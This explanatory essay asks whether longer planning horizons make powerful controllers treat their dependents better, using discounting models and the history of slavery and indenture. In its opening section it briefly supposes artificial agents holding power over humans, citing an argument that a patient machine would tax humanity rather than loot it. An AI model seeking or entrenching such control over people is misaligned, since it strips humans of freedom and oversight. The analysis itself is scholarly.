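# Do longer planning horizons make powerful agents treat dependents better or worse?

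## The claim, and what horizon, discounting and dependence mean

Slave owners, employers and kings have all held power over people whose work they needed, and artificial agents may one day do the same. An old argument in political philosophy and economics holds that the further ahead those in power look, the better they treat the people they depend on. The argument doesn't rely on kindness. Harming these people now means losing work or taxes later, or paying to replace them, so anyone who expects to bear those losses has a reason to limit the harm.

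The *controller* is the party with power, whether an owner, an employer, a ruler or an artificial agent. Its *dependents* are those in its power whose work or output it relies on. The claim therefore excludes people whom a controller can hurt but has no use for, and foresight gives the controller no selfish reason to spare them.

Thomas Hobbes wrote in chapter 19 of *Leviathan* (1651) that no king can be "rich, nor glorious, nor secure" if his subjects are poor, contemptible or too weak to fight. He was arguing for monarchy over rule by assemblies, whose corrupt members may gain more from treachery or civil war than from public prosperity. But he conceded that a monarch may strip any one subject of everything to enrich a favourite. The king's interest is therefore in his subjects as a body, since ruining a single family hardly affects his revenue.

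A controller can have an interest in a dependent's upkeep and still manage it badly. In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith discussed the claim that a slave's wear and tear is at his master's expense. He partly disagreed, because an employer also pays for the wear and tear of free servants, whose wages must be high enough to keep up their supply. He also thought the money for repairing a slave was managed by a "negligent master or careless overseer", whereas a free man looks after himself and does it more cheaply.

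Later versions of the claim include economists' accounts of bandits who settle down and tax the people they used to rob. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies the claim to AI and argues that a patient machine would tax humanity rather than loot it.

Hobbes also gave a reason to think that longer horizons could make powerful agents treat dependents worse. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, he described "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power" and traced it to concern for the future. People want to secure tomorrow's satisfactions as well as today's, and they cannot be sure of keeping what they have without acquiring more. Kings, who already have the most power, therefore try to secure it through laws at home or wars abroad. On this view, a powerful agent that expects a long future has reason to preserve its dependents, but also to defend its hold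 over them, possibly at their expense.

### The discount factor and the effective horizon

The two thoughts are easier to compare with a number for how far ahead a controller looks. A *discount factor* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a decision-maker gives to a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. Economists write it δ, and machine-learning researchers write it γ. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 100 next year counts as 90 today, and a payoff of 100 in two years counts as 81. A payoff *t* periods away gets the weight δ^*t*. A *patient* controller has a δ close to 1.

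The weights 1 + δ + δ² + … add up to 1/(1−δ), which is the usual measure of the *effective horizon*. A controller with δ = 0.9 therefore values an endless income of one coin per period as much as ten coins now. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) uses the formula for artificial agents that learn by trial and error to collect rewards, with δ = 0.5 giving a horizon of 2 steps, 0.875 giving 8 and 0.969 giving about 32.

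| Discount factor δ | Effective horizon 1/(1−δ) | Weight on a payoff ten periods away | Periods that carry 95% of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 299 |

The last column uses a different definition, from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which takes the horizon to be the time that covers all but a chosen small share of the total weight. The two columns of periods differ because the weight declines gradually. When δ is 0.9, about a third of the total weight still lies beyond period 10. The horizon also depends on the length of a period, so a δ of 0.99 means planning for a century if each period is a year, but for about three months if each period is a day.

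Suppose that overworking a group of labourers brings the controller a single gain today but a loss of *c* in every later period, because the labourers are weaker. The discounted loss is *c* × δ/(1−δ), which equals *c* at δ = 0.5, 9*c* at 0.9 and 99*c* at 0.99. A more patient controller therefore needs a larger immediate gain to make overwork worthwhile. This is a simple case of the old claim that longer horizons lead to better treatment of dependents.

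Suppose instead that the controller can pay for guards and informers today, and that they secure an extra *b* in every later period by preventing escapes. They are worth at most *b* × δ/(1−δ), the same multiplier. Patience therefore magnifies an act's lasting effects, whether good or bad for dependents. It counts against cruelty if cruelty reduces output by more than it saves in prevented escapes, and in favour of cruelty if the savings are larger. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found a harmful effect of patience in a formal model of conflict, where waste rose with the value the agents placed on the future.

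Behaviour also doesn't have to change smoothly as the discount factor, δ, rises. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, gave a simulated agent a choice between a reward of 4 at any step and a reward of 1,000 after six steps of holding off. With δ at 0.4 or less, the agent always took the 4 and finished 200 steps with a total of 792. With δ at 0.6 or more, it always waited and finished with 33,000. At 0.5 it wavered. The agent's behaviour changed only between 0.4 and 0.6, and raising δ further made no difference.

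An agent's choice can switch and then switch back as it becomes more patient. In a small example from Samiei and colleagues, one path gives a reward of 10 at once, and the other gives nothing, then 50, then a loss of 50. The second path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which beats 10 only when γ is between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. A very impatient agent takes the 10 because it discounts the later 50 so heavily, and a very patient one takes it because it gives the loss almost as much weight as the gain. If the 50 stands for the proceeds of driving people too hard and the loss for the collapse afterwards, a moderately patient controller does damage that both a less patient and a more patient one would avoid, so a longer horizon makes treatment worse over one range of γ and better over another.

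### Three sources of a long horizon

A single discount rate doesn't show why someone gives less weight to the future. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the formula with one fixed rate in 1937, and he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave that way. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces how his model reduced a century of psychological observation to that one parameter. The paper distinguishes *time preference*, which is wanting satisfaction sooner rather than later, from *time discounting*, which covers any reason for giving less weight to a later consequence. To understand how agents treat dependents, we also need to distinguish three things that can lengthen a horizon.

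A controller may simply care more about later payoffs. This is time preference in the strict sense, and it depends on the controller's tastes or, if the controller is a machine, on its design.

How much a controller discounts the future may also depend on how long it expects to keep its position. John Rae, a Scottish economist whom Frederick and colleagues credit with founding the subject in 1834, observed that people in safe occupations and healthy countries save, while "sailors and soldiers are prodigals". The risk of losing power can be modelled with the same mathematics as impatience. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) build on earlier work by Sozou and interpret the discount factor, δ, as the probability of surviving each step to collect the reward. A ruler who cares equally about every year of his reign but faces a one-in-ten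 chance of overthrow each year will plan as if δ were 0.9. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) converts the discount factor into an expected lifetime, so that a factor of 0.95 corresponds to a mean of 19 further periods.

The two sources of discounting multiply. Someone with a taste-based discount factor of 0.99 and a 90 per cent chance of keeping the post each year has a combined factor of 0.891. This shortens their effective horizon from a hundred years to about nine, so they will look impatient even though they are patient by taste.

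These formulas assume that the controller knows its risk. Fedus and colleagues show that if it is unsure how large the risk is, the weights can fall steeply at first and then level off, a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting. Preferences that follow this pattern can change as the rewards get closer. Many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, yet prefer $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365. A controller that discounts this way might sincerely plan to ease the workload next year, then put it off again when next year arrives.

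Tenure also differs from taste in that a controller can act to lengthen it. A ruler can hardly decide to care more about the year 2060, but he can use money and violence to try to stay in power until then. Hobbes called the right of succession an "artificial eternity of life" because it lets a government outlast the man who heads it, and settling the succession need not hurt anybody. But jailing rivals and disarming the population also lengthen a reign, so the security that gives a king a reason to look after his subjects may come from suppressing them.

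The remaining source is foresight. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk thought people lack the imagination to picture their future wants, and the English economist Arthur Pigou wrote that our "telescopic faculty is defective". A master may care about the next twenty years, expect to own the estate throughout, and still not see that cutting rations this winter will leave him with fewer workers in five years.

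For artificial agents too, the outcomes that matter can lie further ahead than the agent can usefully plan. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the evaluation horizon, over which an agent's results count, from the planning horizon, over which it looks ahead when choosing. They generated 1,000 small random decision problems, set the discount factor for evaluation at 0.99, and had the planner work from limited data. Planning with a smaller discount factor, and so a shorter horizon, could give better results even over the longer evaluation horizon, because a poor model's distant forecasts are misleading. With more data, the best planning horizon lengthened. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) reports a related limit in a simulated task, where the baseline learning algorithm did best at an effective horizon of about 100 steps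 and failed beyond it. Acting short-sightedly can therefore be a sensible response to ignorance, and better information might correct it when appealing to the controller's long-term interest would not.

These sources are hard to tell apart from the outside. An owner who works people to death may be impatient, may expect to sell up soon, or may never have calculated the long-term consequences. Even in the laboratory, estimates of people's discount rates show what Frederick and colleagues call "spectacular variation", and a later review, *Measuring Time Preferences*, finds that choices between earlier and later money partly reflect things other than time preference. Historical evidence is probably most useful on tenure, because we can find out when a contract was due to end or how long a dynasty lasted, but nobody recorded planters' discount factors.

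### Four measures of treatment

"Better treatment", like "horizon", can mean several things. At a minimum, it means that dependents survive, eat and can raise children. The claim looks strongest for this minimum, because a dead worker produces nothing. Smith held that wages could not stay for long below what a man needs to bring up a family, or "the race of such workmen could not last beyond the first generation". A controller who looks five years ahead needs living adults, but only one who looks a generation ahead has a stake in their children. Self-interest may not lead either controller to provide more than the minimum. Smith expected a slave's food to match his "daily necessities", with no surplus in the cheap season.

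Smith believed that a man who works moderately enough to work constantly keeps his health longest and also gets the most done over a year. If he was right, even a master who plans only a year ahead has reason to limit the workload. The length of the horizon matters more when a pace that ruins workers' health yields more this year but less over ten. Smith knew that such paces existed. He reported the belief that a London carpenter kept his full vigour for no more than eight years, though his example was of free men overworking themselves for piece rates.

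A long horizon can also reduce the share of output that dependents keep. Smith observed that in a wage dispute, a landlord or manufacturer could generally live for a year or two on what he had, while many workmen could not last a week. The master might need the workman just as much in the long run, "but the necessity is not so immediate". The side that can wait longer gets better terms, so the same patience that leads a master to keep his workers alive may also let him pay them less.

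The last measure is whether dependents are free to leave or have a say, and the classic statements offer them almost no such freedom. Hobbes tied the king's wealth to his subjects' wealth, but in chapter 21 of the same book he held that subjects are free only in what the sovereign has left unregulated. He added that a sovereign who puts an innocent subject to death sins against God but does the subject no injury. In lectures quoted in AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Slavery*, Smith described slaves' life and property as "intirely at the mercy of another", and said any liberty they had was also at the master's disposal. Thompson allows that even an enslaving machine, if patient, would provide food, health care and education wherever these raised the long-run yield. But people could be healthy, schooled and well fed and still be forbidden to leave. The more years of output a controller expects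 from its dependents, the more it stands to lose if they leave.

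## When keeping a worker alive pays: the owner's calculation

Slave owners could often get more out of a worker in a given year by treating them in ways that shortened their life. An account quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Slave Overseers* describes two ways of running an estate. Owners could give people moderate work and enough food to reach old age, or they could "wear them out before they became useless" and buy new ones. Which was more profitable depended on a few quantities, only one of which was the owner's patience.

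Let *e* be the intensity of one worker's labor, *y*(*e*) the worker's yearly output minus the cost of food and keep, and *m*(*e*) the chance that the worker dies during the year. Both output and risk rise with *e* over the range an owner would consider.

### When the owner can buy a replacement

Suppose the owner can replace a dead worker next year at a price *P*. Seen from today, that bill is δ*P*, and it arrives with probability *m*(*e*), so the expected profit from a year's work is *y*(*e*) − δ·*m*(*e*)·*P*. The owner does best by raising the intensity until a little more of it would add as much to the expected bill as to output:

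*y*′(*e*) = δ·*m*′(*e*)·*P*

Here *y*′ and *m*′ are the extra output and the extra risk of death from slightly harder work.

In an invented example, an owner can choose normal work, which nets 10 coins a year at a 3 per cent annual risk of death, or hard driving, which nets 14 coins at a 10 per cent risk. If those risks stay constant, a worker lasts about 33 years on average under normal work and 10 under hard driving. Hard driving brings in 4 extra coins a year, but the additional 7 percentage points of risk cost the owner 0.07 × δ*P*. Normal work is therefore more profitable only if *P* is more than about 57/δ.

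At a price of 30, the extra deaths cost at most 2.1 coins a year, so every owner drives hard, even one with δ = 1. He clears 11 coins a year per worker by driving hard and 9.1 by sparing, and a tenth of his workers will die every year as long as the price stays at 30.

At a price of 65, whether an owner spares his workers depends on his patience. An owner with δ = 0.95 spares them because the extra deaths would cost him about 4.3 coins a year, while an owner with δ = 0.8 doesn't, because they would cost him only about 3.6. The switch comes at a δ of roughly 0.88. Even here, the discount factor has only a small effect because the whole loss falls next year. Raising δ from 0.8 to 0.99 increases the present value of a given replacement bill by less than a quarter.

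### When nobody can be bought

If the owner can't replace the worker, a death costs him everything the worker would have produced from next year on. Call the value of a living worker *V*. It consists of this year's output plus next year's *V*, discounted and multiplied by the chance of survival:

*V* = *y*(*e*) + δ(1 − *m*(*e*))*V*, which gives *V* = *y*(*e*) / (1 − δ(1 − *m*(*e*)))

The rule for the best intensity is the same as before with *V* in place of *P*, so *y*′(*e*) = δ·*m*′(*e*)·*V*. The discount factor now affects the rule both directly and through *V*, which grows as δ rises. A worker is worth 50 coins to an owner with δ = 0.8, 127 at 0.95 and 252 at 0.99.

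In the example, sparing the worker gives a *V* of 10/(1 − 0.97δ) and driving the worker hard gives 14/(1 − 0.90δ). The two are equal when δ is about 0.87, and a more patient owner, with a higher δ, spares the worker.

The case with replacement needs the same correction. An impatient owner with δ = 0.8 won't replace a dead worker, because a new one costs 65 and is worth only 50 to him. If an owner can't sell workers either, a death costs him the smaller of *P* and *V*. The table gives the present value of that loss in coins, and sparing the worker pays when it exceeds 57.

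| Discount factor δ | Replacement at 30 | Replacement at 65 | No replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24, drives hard | 40, drives hard | 40, drives hard |
| 0.9 | 27, drives hard | 59, spares | 71, spares |
| 0.95 | 29, drives hard | 62, spares | 121, spares |
| 0.99 | 30, drives hard | 64, spares | 249, spares |

In the last two columns the owner switches at nearly the same δ, but his motive to spare the worker is much stronger in the last one. With δ = 0.99, he would give up at most 4.5 coins of yearly output to avoid the extra 7 points of risk if a replacement costs 65, and more than 17 if he can't get one. A richer harvest could therefore tempt him back to driving the worker hard if he can buy a replacement at that price, but not if he can't get one. Longer horizons protect irreplaceable dependents well, but they do little for those who are cheap to replace.

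The price also depends on *V*. Owners who can't bring in new people have to bid for those already there, which pushes *P* towards what a worker is worth to the buyer who values them most. Imports hold *P* down. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, draws a similar distinction for the northern United States. Without imports, slavery could survive there only if slaves earned as much at the margin as in the South, but with imports, their capitalised earnings only had to cover the import price. Sugar planters buying from slave ships also faced an import price.

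Where owners can borrow and lend, δ also depends on the interest rate as well as the owner's own patience. Jenny Bourne, an economic historian, reports that American masters earned returns on slaves comparable to those on other assets. An owner who treats workers as one investment among several will discount their output at the market interest rate. The switching point of 0.87 corresponds to an interest rate of about 14.5 per cent, and a δ of 0.8 to 25 per cent. A planter with large debts at high interest may therefore work people to death even if he is patient by nature. Overcoming Bias' *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, a blog post on planters' management advice, makes the same point about high interest rates, though it excludes the US South.

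### The last years of a term

Suppose now that the worker goes free after a fixed number of years instead of serving for life, that the owner has no replacement, and that δ is 0.95. We can find the owner's best choice by working backward from the final year. In that year he loses nothing if the worker dies on the last day, so he drives hard and gets 14 coins. With two years left, a death would cost him only those final 14 coins, so he drives hard again.

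Calculated backward from the final year, the value of the remaining term is 14 coins with one year left, then 26, 36, 45, 52, 59 and, with seven years left, 64. Sparing the worker this year pays only if the years after it are worth more than about 60 coins (57/0.95), which happens when eight or more years remain, counting this one.

The owner therefore drives a five-year servant hard for the whole term, which lowers the servant's chance of surviving it from 86 per cent under normal work to 59 per cent. A ten-year servant gets three years of normal work and then seven of hard driving, so conditions worsen as freedom approaches. Richard Ligon's account of five-year servants on Barbados is the best-known historical complaint of this kind.

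Making the owner more patient barely helps workers. With δ = 1, the owner spares those with at least six years left, instead of eight. A servant with five years left is no better off, because however much the owner cares about the distant future, the servant will have left by then.

A right to sell can give an owner with a short horizon a reason to keep a worker alive. A slave owner who plans to leave the colony next year still loses 65 coins if a worker he could have sold for that price dies first. The price reflects the buyer's longer horizon, at least if buyers can tell a healthy worker from a worn-out one. A right to sell an indentured servant doesn't have the same effect, because the buyer gets only the years left on the contract.

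This result seems to conflict with Barzel's *An Economic Analysis of Slavery* (1977), which treats indenture as a milder version of the slave contract, with a few years of slavelike service in return for better earnings later and often a substantial payment at the end. Barzel expects people who enter bondage voluntarily to get better terms than captives, who lose all the income that an owner can extract from them. Both arguments can hold, because Barzel's is about the terms workers can hold out for before they sign, while the end-of-term calculation is about the pace of work afterward. A servant could have a milder contract and still be more likely to die under it, unless the contract limited the workload and somebody enforced the limit.

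### What owners paid to protect

Barzel assumes a slave owner who maximises wealth and neither likes nor dislikes his slaves. This owner paces the work over a slave's whole career, as a free worker would pace his own, but he gains nothing from the slave's leisure or comfort and so provides neither for its own sake. Barzel compares an owner who starved his workers to a truck owner who gave his truck no fuel. He cites the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, who found that American slaves ate at least 10 per cent more calories than free people. Barzel doesn't see this as a sign of kindness, since people made to work harder need more food. He acknowledges that other historians dispute Fogel and Engerman's related findings on productivity.

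Barzel's discussion of childbirth shows the role of *P* most clearly. Fogel and Engerman had found that slave women died in childbirth less often than southern white women, while slave infants died more often than white infants, which they called a "strange paradox". Barzel explains it by prices. A woman of childbearing age sold for about $400 to $500, so an owner would spend up to that much to save her. A baby sold for about a tenth as much, so an owner would spend only about $50 to save it. A poor white family might be unable to borrow $400 to save the mother, but might well spend more than $50 to save the child.

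Owners' interest in their workers' health improved slaves' diet, but it also gave owners a reason to control slaves' choices. Barzel points out that owners almost everywhere supplied food, clothing and housing in kind, because slaves with cash would have spent it on what they wanted instead of on what kept them productive. Some planters gave out rations on a Wednesday so that people couldn't trade them for whiskey on Sunday. One plantation manager had a standing offer to buy out the neighbouring liquor sellers for much more than their land was worth.

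Losing a worker cost more than the worker's market price. In *Turnover Cost and the Distribution of Slave Labor in Anglo-America*, Hanes (1996) argues that turnover costs, meaning the cost of finding a new worker and of going without one in the meantime, were especially high in domestic service and in rural businesses such as farms and ironworks. He argues that this is why employers there chose slaves over free workers, who could quit. Where there was no slavery, the same kinds of employer used indentured servants, employment agencies or pay that workers received only if they stayed.

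In the example, if a vacancy also spoils 15 coins' worth of harvest, replacing a worker priced at 50 costs 65, which is enough to make the owner with δ = 0.95 spare his workers. But Hanes's employers responded to high turnover costs mainly by making it harder to leave. A worker who runs away costs the owner as much as one who dies, and chaining workers prevents only escape. So when replacement cost rises, we should expect workers to survive longer but have less freedom.

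In *The Optimal Utilization of Slaves*, a study of the American South, Canarella and Tomaske (1975) modelled a master who combines force with "bribes", meaning payments and small favours. They left out working slaves to death because they saw no evidence that southern planters did it systematically. They added that it would belong in the model where slaves were cheap because wars or political oppression produced captives anyway. That case corresponds to the example with *P* at 30, so findings from the South, where slaves were expensive, may not hold there.

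### When hard driving doesn't pay

All of this assumes that driving workers hard raises output. Fenoaltea argues that whether it does depends on the task. Fear of pain can extract effort, which is most of what hauling or digging needs. But it also makes people anxious and therefore careless, so masters did better to reward work that needs care, such as tending vines. In the silver mines of colonial Potosí, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men at the seam were free.

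Careless or resentful workers can also damage the property they work with. Fenoaltea estimates that the average American slave worked with about $200 of buildings, animals and other property that he or she could damage, a quarter of what the slave was worth. In a Roman vineyard, the vines and other improvements alone were worth about as much per slave as an ordinary labourer.

If hard driving in the example netted 9 coins instead of 14, because frightened workers ruined the vines, an owner would spare his workers at any discount factor. So for some kinds of work, an owner's patience doesn't affect whether he spares his workers.

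In *Slavery and Freedom*, Dari-Mattiacci explains the same pattern in ancient Rome by how well masters could observe slaves' work. If a master can easily tell whether a slave has worked, the slave complies with a threat and the master needn't carry it out. If the work is complex, the master often misjudges it, so he punishes slaves who did work and has to threaten harsher penalties to have any effect. These punishments injure or kill slaves he has paid to buy and train, so he switches to rewards. Dari-Mattiacci's later article, *Slavery and Information* (2013), uses the same mechanism to explain which slaves masters freed.

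A longer horizon makes a worker's lasting injury more costly to the owner, but it favours rewards over threats mainly where mistakes are common. A patient owner whose gang does simple digging can still rely on threats.

### Overseers paid by the crop

On large plantations, an overseer often set the pace of work instead of the owner. The British writer James Stirling, in *The Life of Plantation Field Hands* (1857), noted that some owners visited their estates once a year or never. He quoted a report to a committee of slaveholders which conceded that self-interest did not restrain overseers, because they did not own the slaves. Overseers usually aimed for the largest possible crop that year, and masters often encouraged this without meaning to.

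In the example, an overseer whose pay rises with the crop compares 14 with 10 and drives the gang hard. He ignores δ·*m*·*P* because the owner pays for the replacements. A patient owner, a high slave price or a longer contract won't change the overseer's choice as long as the owner keeps the gang at full strength.

According to Overcoming Bias, few overseers had a direct stake in the farm's profits, and many owners understood that such a stake would tempt overseers, who often changed jobs, to overwork the slaves. Overseers on fixed pay were still tempted, because owners judged them by visible results, and a good harvest was easier to see than slow damage to people's health. Charging overseers for each death would not have penalized them for wearing people out without killing them.

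Stirling thought that slaves on small farms, who worked beside the owner and his children, were probably the best off. He attributed this to personal regard. We would also expect this from the overseer problem, since the owner of a small farm set the pace of work himself and would have to buy any replacement.

### Cruelty, resistance and law

The calculation assumes that the owner wants money and can work out what is profitable. Stirling doubted both. He wrote that slavery evokes "passions more powerful even than the love of gain", and that thoughts of distant profit do little to restrain a violent man. He also cited Cuba, where owners worked slaves to death, as evidence that self-interest was no protection. Cuba is weaker evidence against the calculation than it seems, because an owner who can replace workers cheaply may profit from working them to death. The point about violence is harder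 to answer. Overcoming Bias concludes from planters' own writings that owners imposed many rules that had little direct connection to shirking, theft or escape, and most often punished violations with beatings. It suggests that they did so partly to display dominance. A longer planning horizon does little to protect workers from an owner who will give up profit to be cruel.

Slaves could also resist, which made driving them hard less profitable and sometimes won concessions. Barzel describes a man whose labour should have earned an estate $150 a year, but who brought in $18 and cost $45 in medical bills. The executor offered to let him buy his freedom for about $400, and he soon raised the money through extra work in a tobacco factory and some help from his brother.

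Barzel argues that if a master set each person's quota by apparent strength, everyone would have a reason to look weak. Many masters therefore set one quota for a whole gang or a broad class of workers. Stronger people could finish by two in the afternoon, while a weaker person might die of exhaustion trying to keep up. By this argument, even an owner who cared only about profit would let some valuable workers die, because excusing them would encourage others to feign weakness. Barzel admits that his evidence is thin and that he drew some of his hypotheses from the same history he used to test them.

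Law can make harsh treatment more or less profitable for owners. One reason slaveholders would accept limits on their own power, Canarella and Tomaske suggest, is that a brutally treated slave may escape and threaten other free people. The master bears only part of that danger, so even a patient master has too little incentive to prevent it. They also note that others may subsidise the master's use of force. Public patrols that catch runaways, for example, would make harsh treatment cheaper for every owner in the district.

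## Fixed terms compared with ownership for life

The end-of-term calculation implies that a master has less reason to protect a servant who will leave in five years than a slave he expects to keep for life. A clean test would compare two groups that did the same work under the same laws, cost the same to replace, and differed only in *tenure*, meaning how long their controllers expected to keep them. No historical case meets all of these conditions, but several meet one or two.

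| Contrast | Tenure | Cost of replacing someone | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servants and slaves in Barbados and Virginia | Usually five years, against life | A new contract, against the price of a slave | Legal rights, disease, who was recruited |
| Native labour granted by the Spanish Crown, and native slaves | A few years or two generations, against life | No market for grants, against cheap captives | Epidemics, war, bans on sale and relocation |
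| Hired gangs and plantation slaves in the Caribbean | Days or weeks for the hirer, against life | Nothing for the hirer, against the price of a slave | Hired gangs did the deadliest task |
| Leased prisoners and earlier slaves in the US South | A sentence or a lease, against life | Very little, against a high price | Legal status, type of work |

### Servants and slaves on Barbados

In the late 1640s, planters on the English island of Barbados used both enslaved Africans and indentured servants from Britain and Ireland. Ligon wrote in *A true & exact history of the island of Barbados* (1657) that masters kept slaves "with greater care then the servants, who are theirs but for five yeers". He thought the servants had the worse lives while their terms lasted.

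On the day they landed, servants had to build their own huts from sticks and plantain leaves or sleep on the ground. From the next morning they worked ten hours a day and ate potatoes, beans or maize porridge. Overseers beat those who complained, and anyone who resisted had their term of service doubled. Ligon saw an overseer beat a servant on the head with a cane until he bled, for a trivial fault.

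Ligon's description of the slaves' lives shows little sign of greater care. They slept on bare boards with no covering. Each got one bunch of plantains a week, with water to drink. Before the island grew enough plantains, they had eaten much the same food as the servants. Ligon was a poor judge of how well they lived, since he called them "happy people, whom so little contents".

Ligon was also careless with numbers. When he left the island in 1650, it had about 30,000 European inhabitants and 12,800 Africans. In his book he put the Europeans at 50,000 or more, and three pages later he wrote that Africans outnumbered them by more than two to one. He had watched both groups at work during his three years there, but from the point of view of a plantation manager.

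Even in his own account, tenure explains only part of how masters treated servants. He wrote that treatment depended on whether the master was merciful or cruel, and that it improved a good deal as "discreeter and better natur'd men" came to run the island. By then most servants had hammocks, dry clothes to change into and meat two or three times a week, although their legal term was still five years.

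One planter, Colonel Walrond, sent to England for warm gowns for his servants to rest in after work. Ligon thought Walrond lost nothing by this kindness, because the servants worked hard for him and took care to prevent accidents. A pipe knocked out against a dry stump could set fire to a whole field of cane, and two planters had recently lost at least £10,000 worth of cane in such fires. Even a master whose servants had only a year left wanted to avoid a fire that season, so he had a reason to treat them well that didn't depend on a long horizon.

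Cruelty could also put masters in immediate danger. Shortly before Ligon left, a large group of servants planned to cut their masters' throats and take over the island. One of them revealed the plot the day before it was due to begin, and the authorities executed eighteen of its leaders.

*White Labour in Black Slave Plantation Society and Economy* (Beckles 1980), a study of Barbadian servants based on laws, council minutes and wills, provides better evidence. Beckles found little difference between servants and slaves in food or shelter. Both lived mainly on imported maize, salted meat and fish, and local roots. Their huts were identical, and their clothes were made of the same basic material. Any difference in food may have favoured the servants, who ate the meat when an ox died, while the slaves got the head, skin and entrails.

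The clearest sign of greater care for slaves is how planters treated new arrivals. They customarily gave Africans light tasks during a period of "seasoning", but they sent servants straight into the fields. We'd expect this if tenure mattered, because light tasks at the start mean less work early in exchange for more in later years, and each month of them uses up a sixtieth of a five-year term. But the purchase price may also have mattered. Ligon reported that the best enslaved men cost £30, and a planter might protect such a large outlay even if he expected to sell up soon.

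The treatment of sick servants also fits the end-of-term calculation. In the island's servant code of 1661, legislators complained that many masters avoided paying for sick servants' recovery by releasing them from the rest of their terms or turning them out. Many of these servants died. Nursing a servant back to health made sense for the master only if enough of the contract remained to repay the expense. The code imposed a fine of 2,200 pounds of sugar, but the servant had to prove that the illness or injury was not his own fault.

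Contracts also gave masters a small financial reason to prefer that servants not finish their terms. A servant who finished was owed £10 or its equivalent in goods, a third of the price of the best enslaved man, and the master saved this money if the servant died first. Some masters tried to avoid paying even when the servant survived. In 1656 Captain John Symonds ignored the governor's order to pay Daniel Duncombe and beat Duncombe for complaining.

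Masters could also lengthen the terms. A court added a year to Ann Pace's service for having a child, although Beckles estimates that her pregnancy would have lost her master only a month or two of work. Jeremy Taylor got four more years for marrying without a licence. When Thomas Carter stayed away a day longer than his master allowed, the master added a year, which the law permitted. The governor cancelled it, but Beckles attributes this to a feud between the governor and the master. By the logic of the calculation, an extra year gave a master slightly more reason to preserve a servant, though it also took away a year of the servant's freedom.

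Unlike slaves, servants could complain to a magistrate or the governor. In 1640 the council freed John Thomas, whose masters had hung him up by the hands and put lit matches between his fingers, and ordered them to pay 5,000 pounds of cotton for his treatment. Patrick Cornelius won his freedom in 1656 after a punishment deprived him of the free use of his left leg. The threat of losing a servant gave masters another reason to avoid injuring one severely, even when little time was left on the contract.

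In practice, this protection was weak. Beckles found few such cases and thinks servants feared reprisals, since planters later discriminated in hiring against those who had sued. When one governor removed mistreated servants from their masters in 1630, the planters turned against him and he lost his post within the year. The 1661 code required a coroner to examine every dead servant's body, because some masters had killed servants and buried them quickly. Around 1680 a later governor reported that some were still doing so. He had himself reprieved a planter, Charles Grimlin, who had murdered his maid.

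Planters also had a reason beyond labour to look after servants, because they relied on white servants and former servants to serve in the militia against foreign invaders and slave revolts. By the 1680s they knew that harsh treatment was driving freed servants off the island and making the others unwilling to fight. In 1689 the legislators passed an act that still let masters punish servants but barred them from breaking the skin or disabling them. The planters as a group had a long horizon, since they would need a militia for decades, but each master gained only a small part of the benefit from treating his own servants well.

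In 1688 Sir Thomas Montgomery wrote from Barbados that servants lacked "the merest necessities" and that many died daily as a result. Letters and court cases like these prove that masters did terrible things to servants, but not that servants died at a higher rate than slaves. To settle that, we'd need death rates for servants and slaves of similar age who had spent the same time on the island. Even then, disease would complicate the comparison, because Europeans and West Africans arrived with different resistance to malaria and yellow fever.

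The two groups also did the same work for only a short time. By 1667 slaves had largely replaced servants in the fields, although one visitor still saw gangs of servants working there without shirts or shoes. Planters increasingly used servants as skilled workers and overseers. If servants lived longer than slaves after that, it might only be because they no longer did the digging and cane cutting.

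Comparing servants with one another avoids some of these problems. Voluntary servants often served about five years, while convicts and political prisoners generally got ten. If the length of the term mattered most, masters should have taken better care of the prisoners, at least at first. Beckles quotes a petition to Parliament from rebels whom planters had bought in the 1650s. They described grinding at the mills, tending furnaces and digging in the heat, with nothing to eat but potatoes, and said that dogs in England had better huts than theirs. Nothing in the petition suggests that a ten-year term improved their treatment. But the rebels had good reason to make their case as strongly as they could, and planters may have been harsher to prisoners than to voluntary servants.

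### The same fields in Virginia

Beverley's *The History and Present State of Virginia* (1705) comes closer to comparing servants and slaves who did the same work. Beverley wrote that male servants and slaves of both sexes tilled the ground and planted tobacco and corn together, and that their overseers and many planters did all of this work too. He mentioned "some Distinction" in food and clothing, apparently in the servants' favour.

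The work did differ for women. Planters rarely put white women to field work if they were useful for anything else, but they commonly sent enslaved women to the fields. The colony taxed masters heavily for female servants who did field work, while it taxed enslaved women at the same rate wherever they worked. The tax gave planters a reason to keep servant women out of the fields, whatever the length of their contracts.

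Beverley listed a dozen legal protections for servants. They could complain to any justice of the peace without a fee, and county courts could order a master to provide decent food, clothing and lodging. If the master disobeyed, the court could sell the servant to a kinder one. At the end of the term, a servant was due two suits of clothes and fifteen bushels of corn, enough for a year.

One of these rules is directly relevant to the end-of-term problem. If a master mistreated a servant who had fallen sick or lame in his service, the churchwardens could board the servant with another planter and charge the master until the servant's date of freedom, after which the parish paid. A master could therefore no longer save money by neglecting an injured servant. But a master who lamed a servant in the last month of the contract would owe very little.

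If Beverley was right, people with shorter terms in Virginia were treated no worse than those owned for life, and in some ways better, the opposite of what Ligon reported. Law and race could easily explain this. But Beverley was a planter, and he wrote partly to answer stories in England about the colony's cruelty. He described what the laws required, and masters in Barbados had ignored laws there. His account is good evidence that the two groups of men did the same tasks, but weaker evidence that masters treated either group well.

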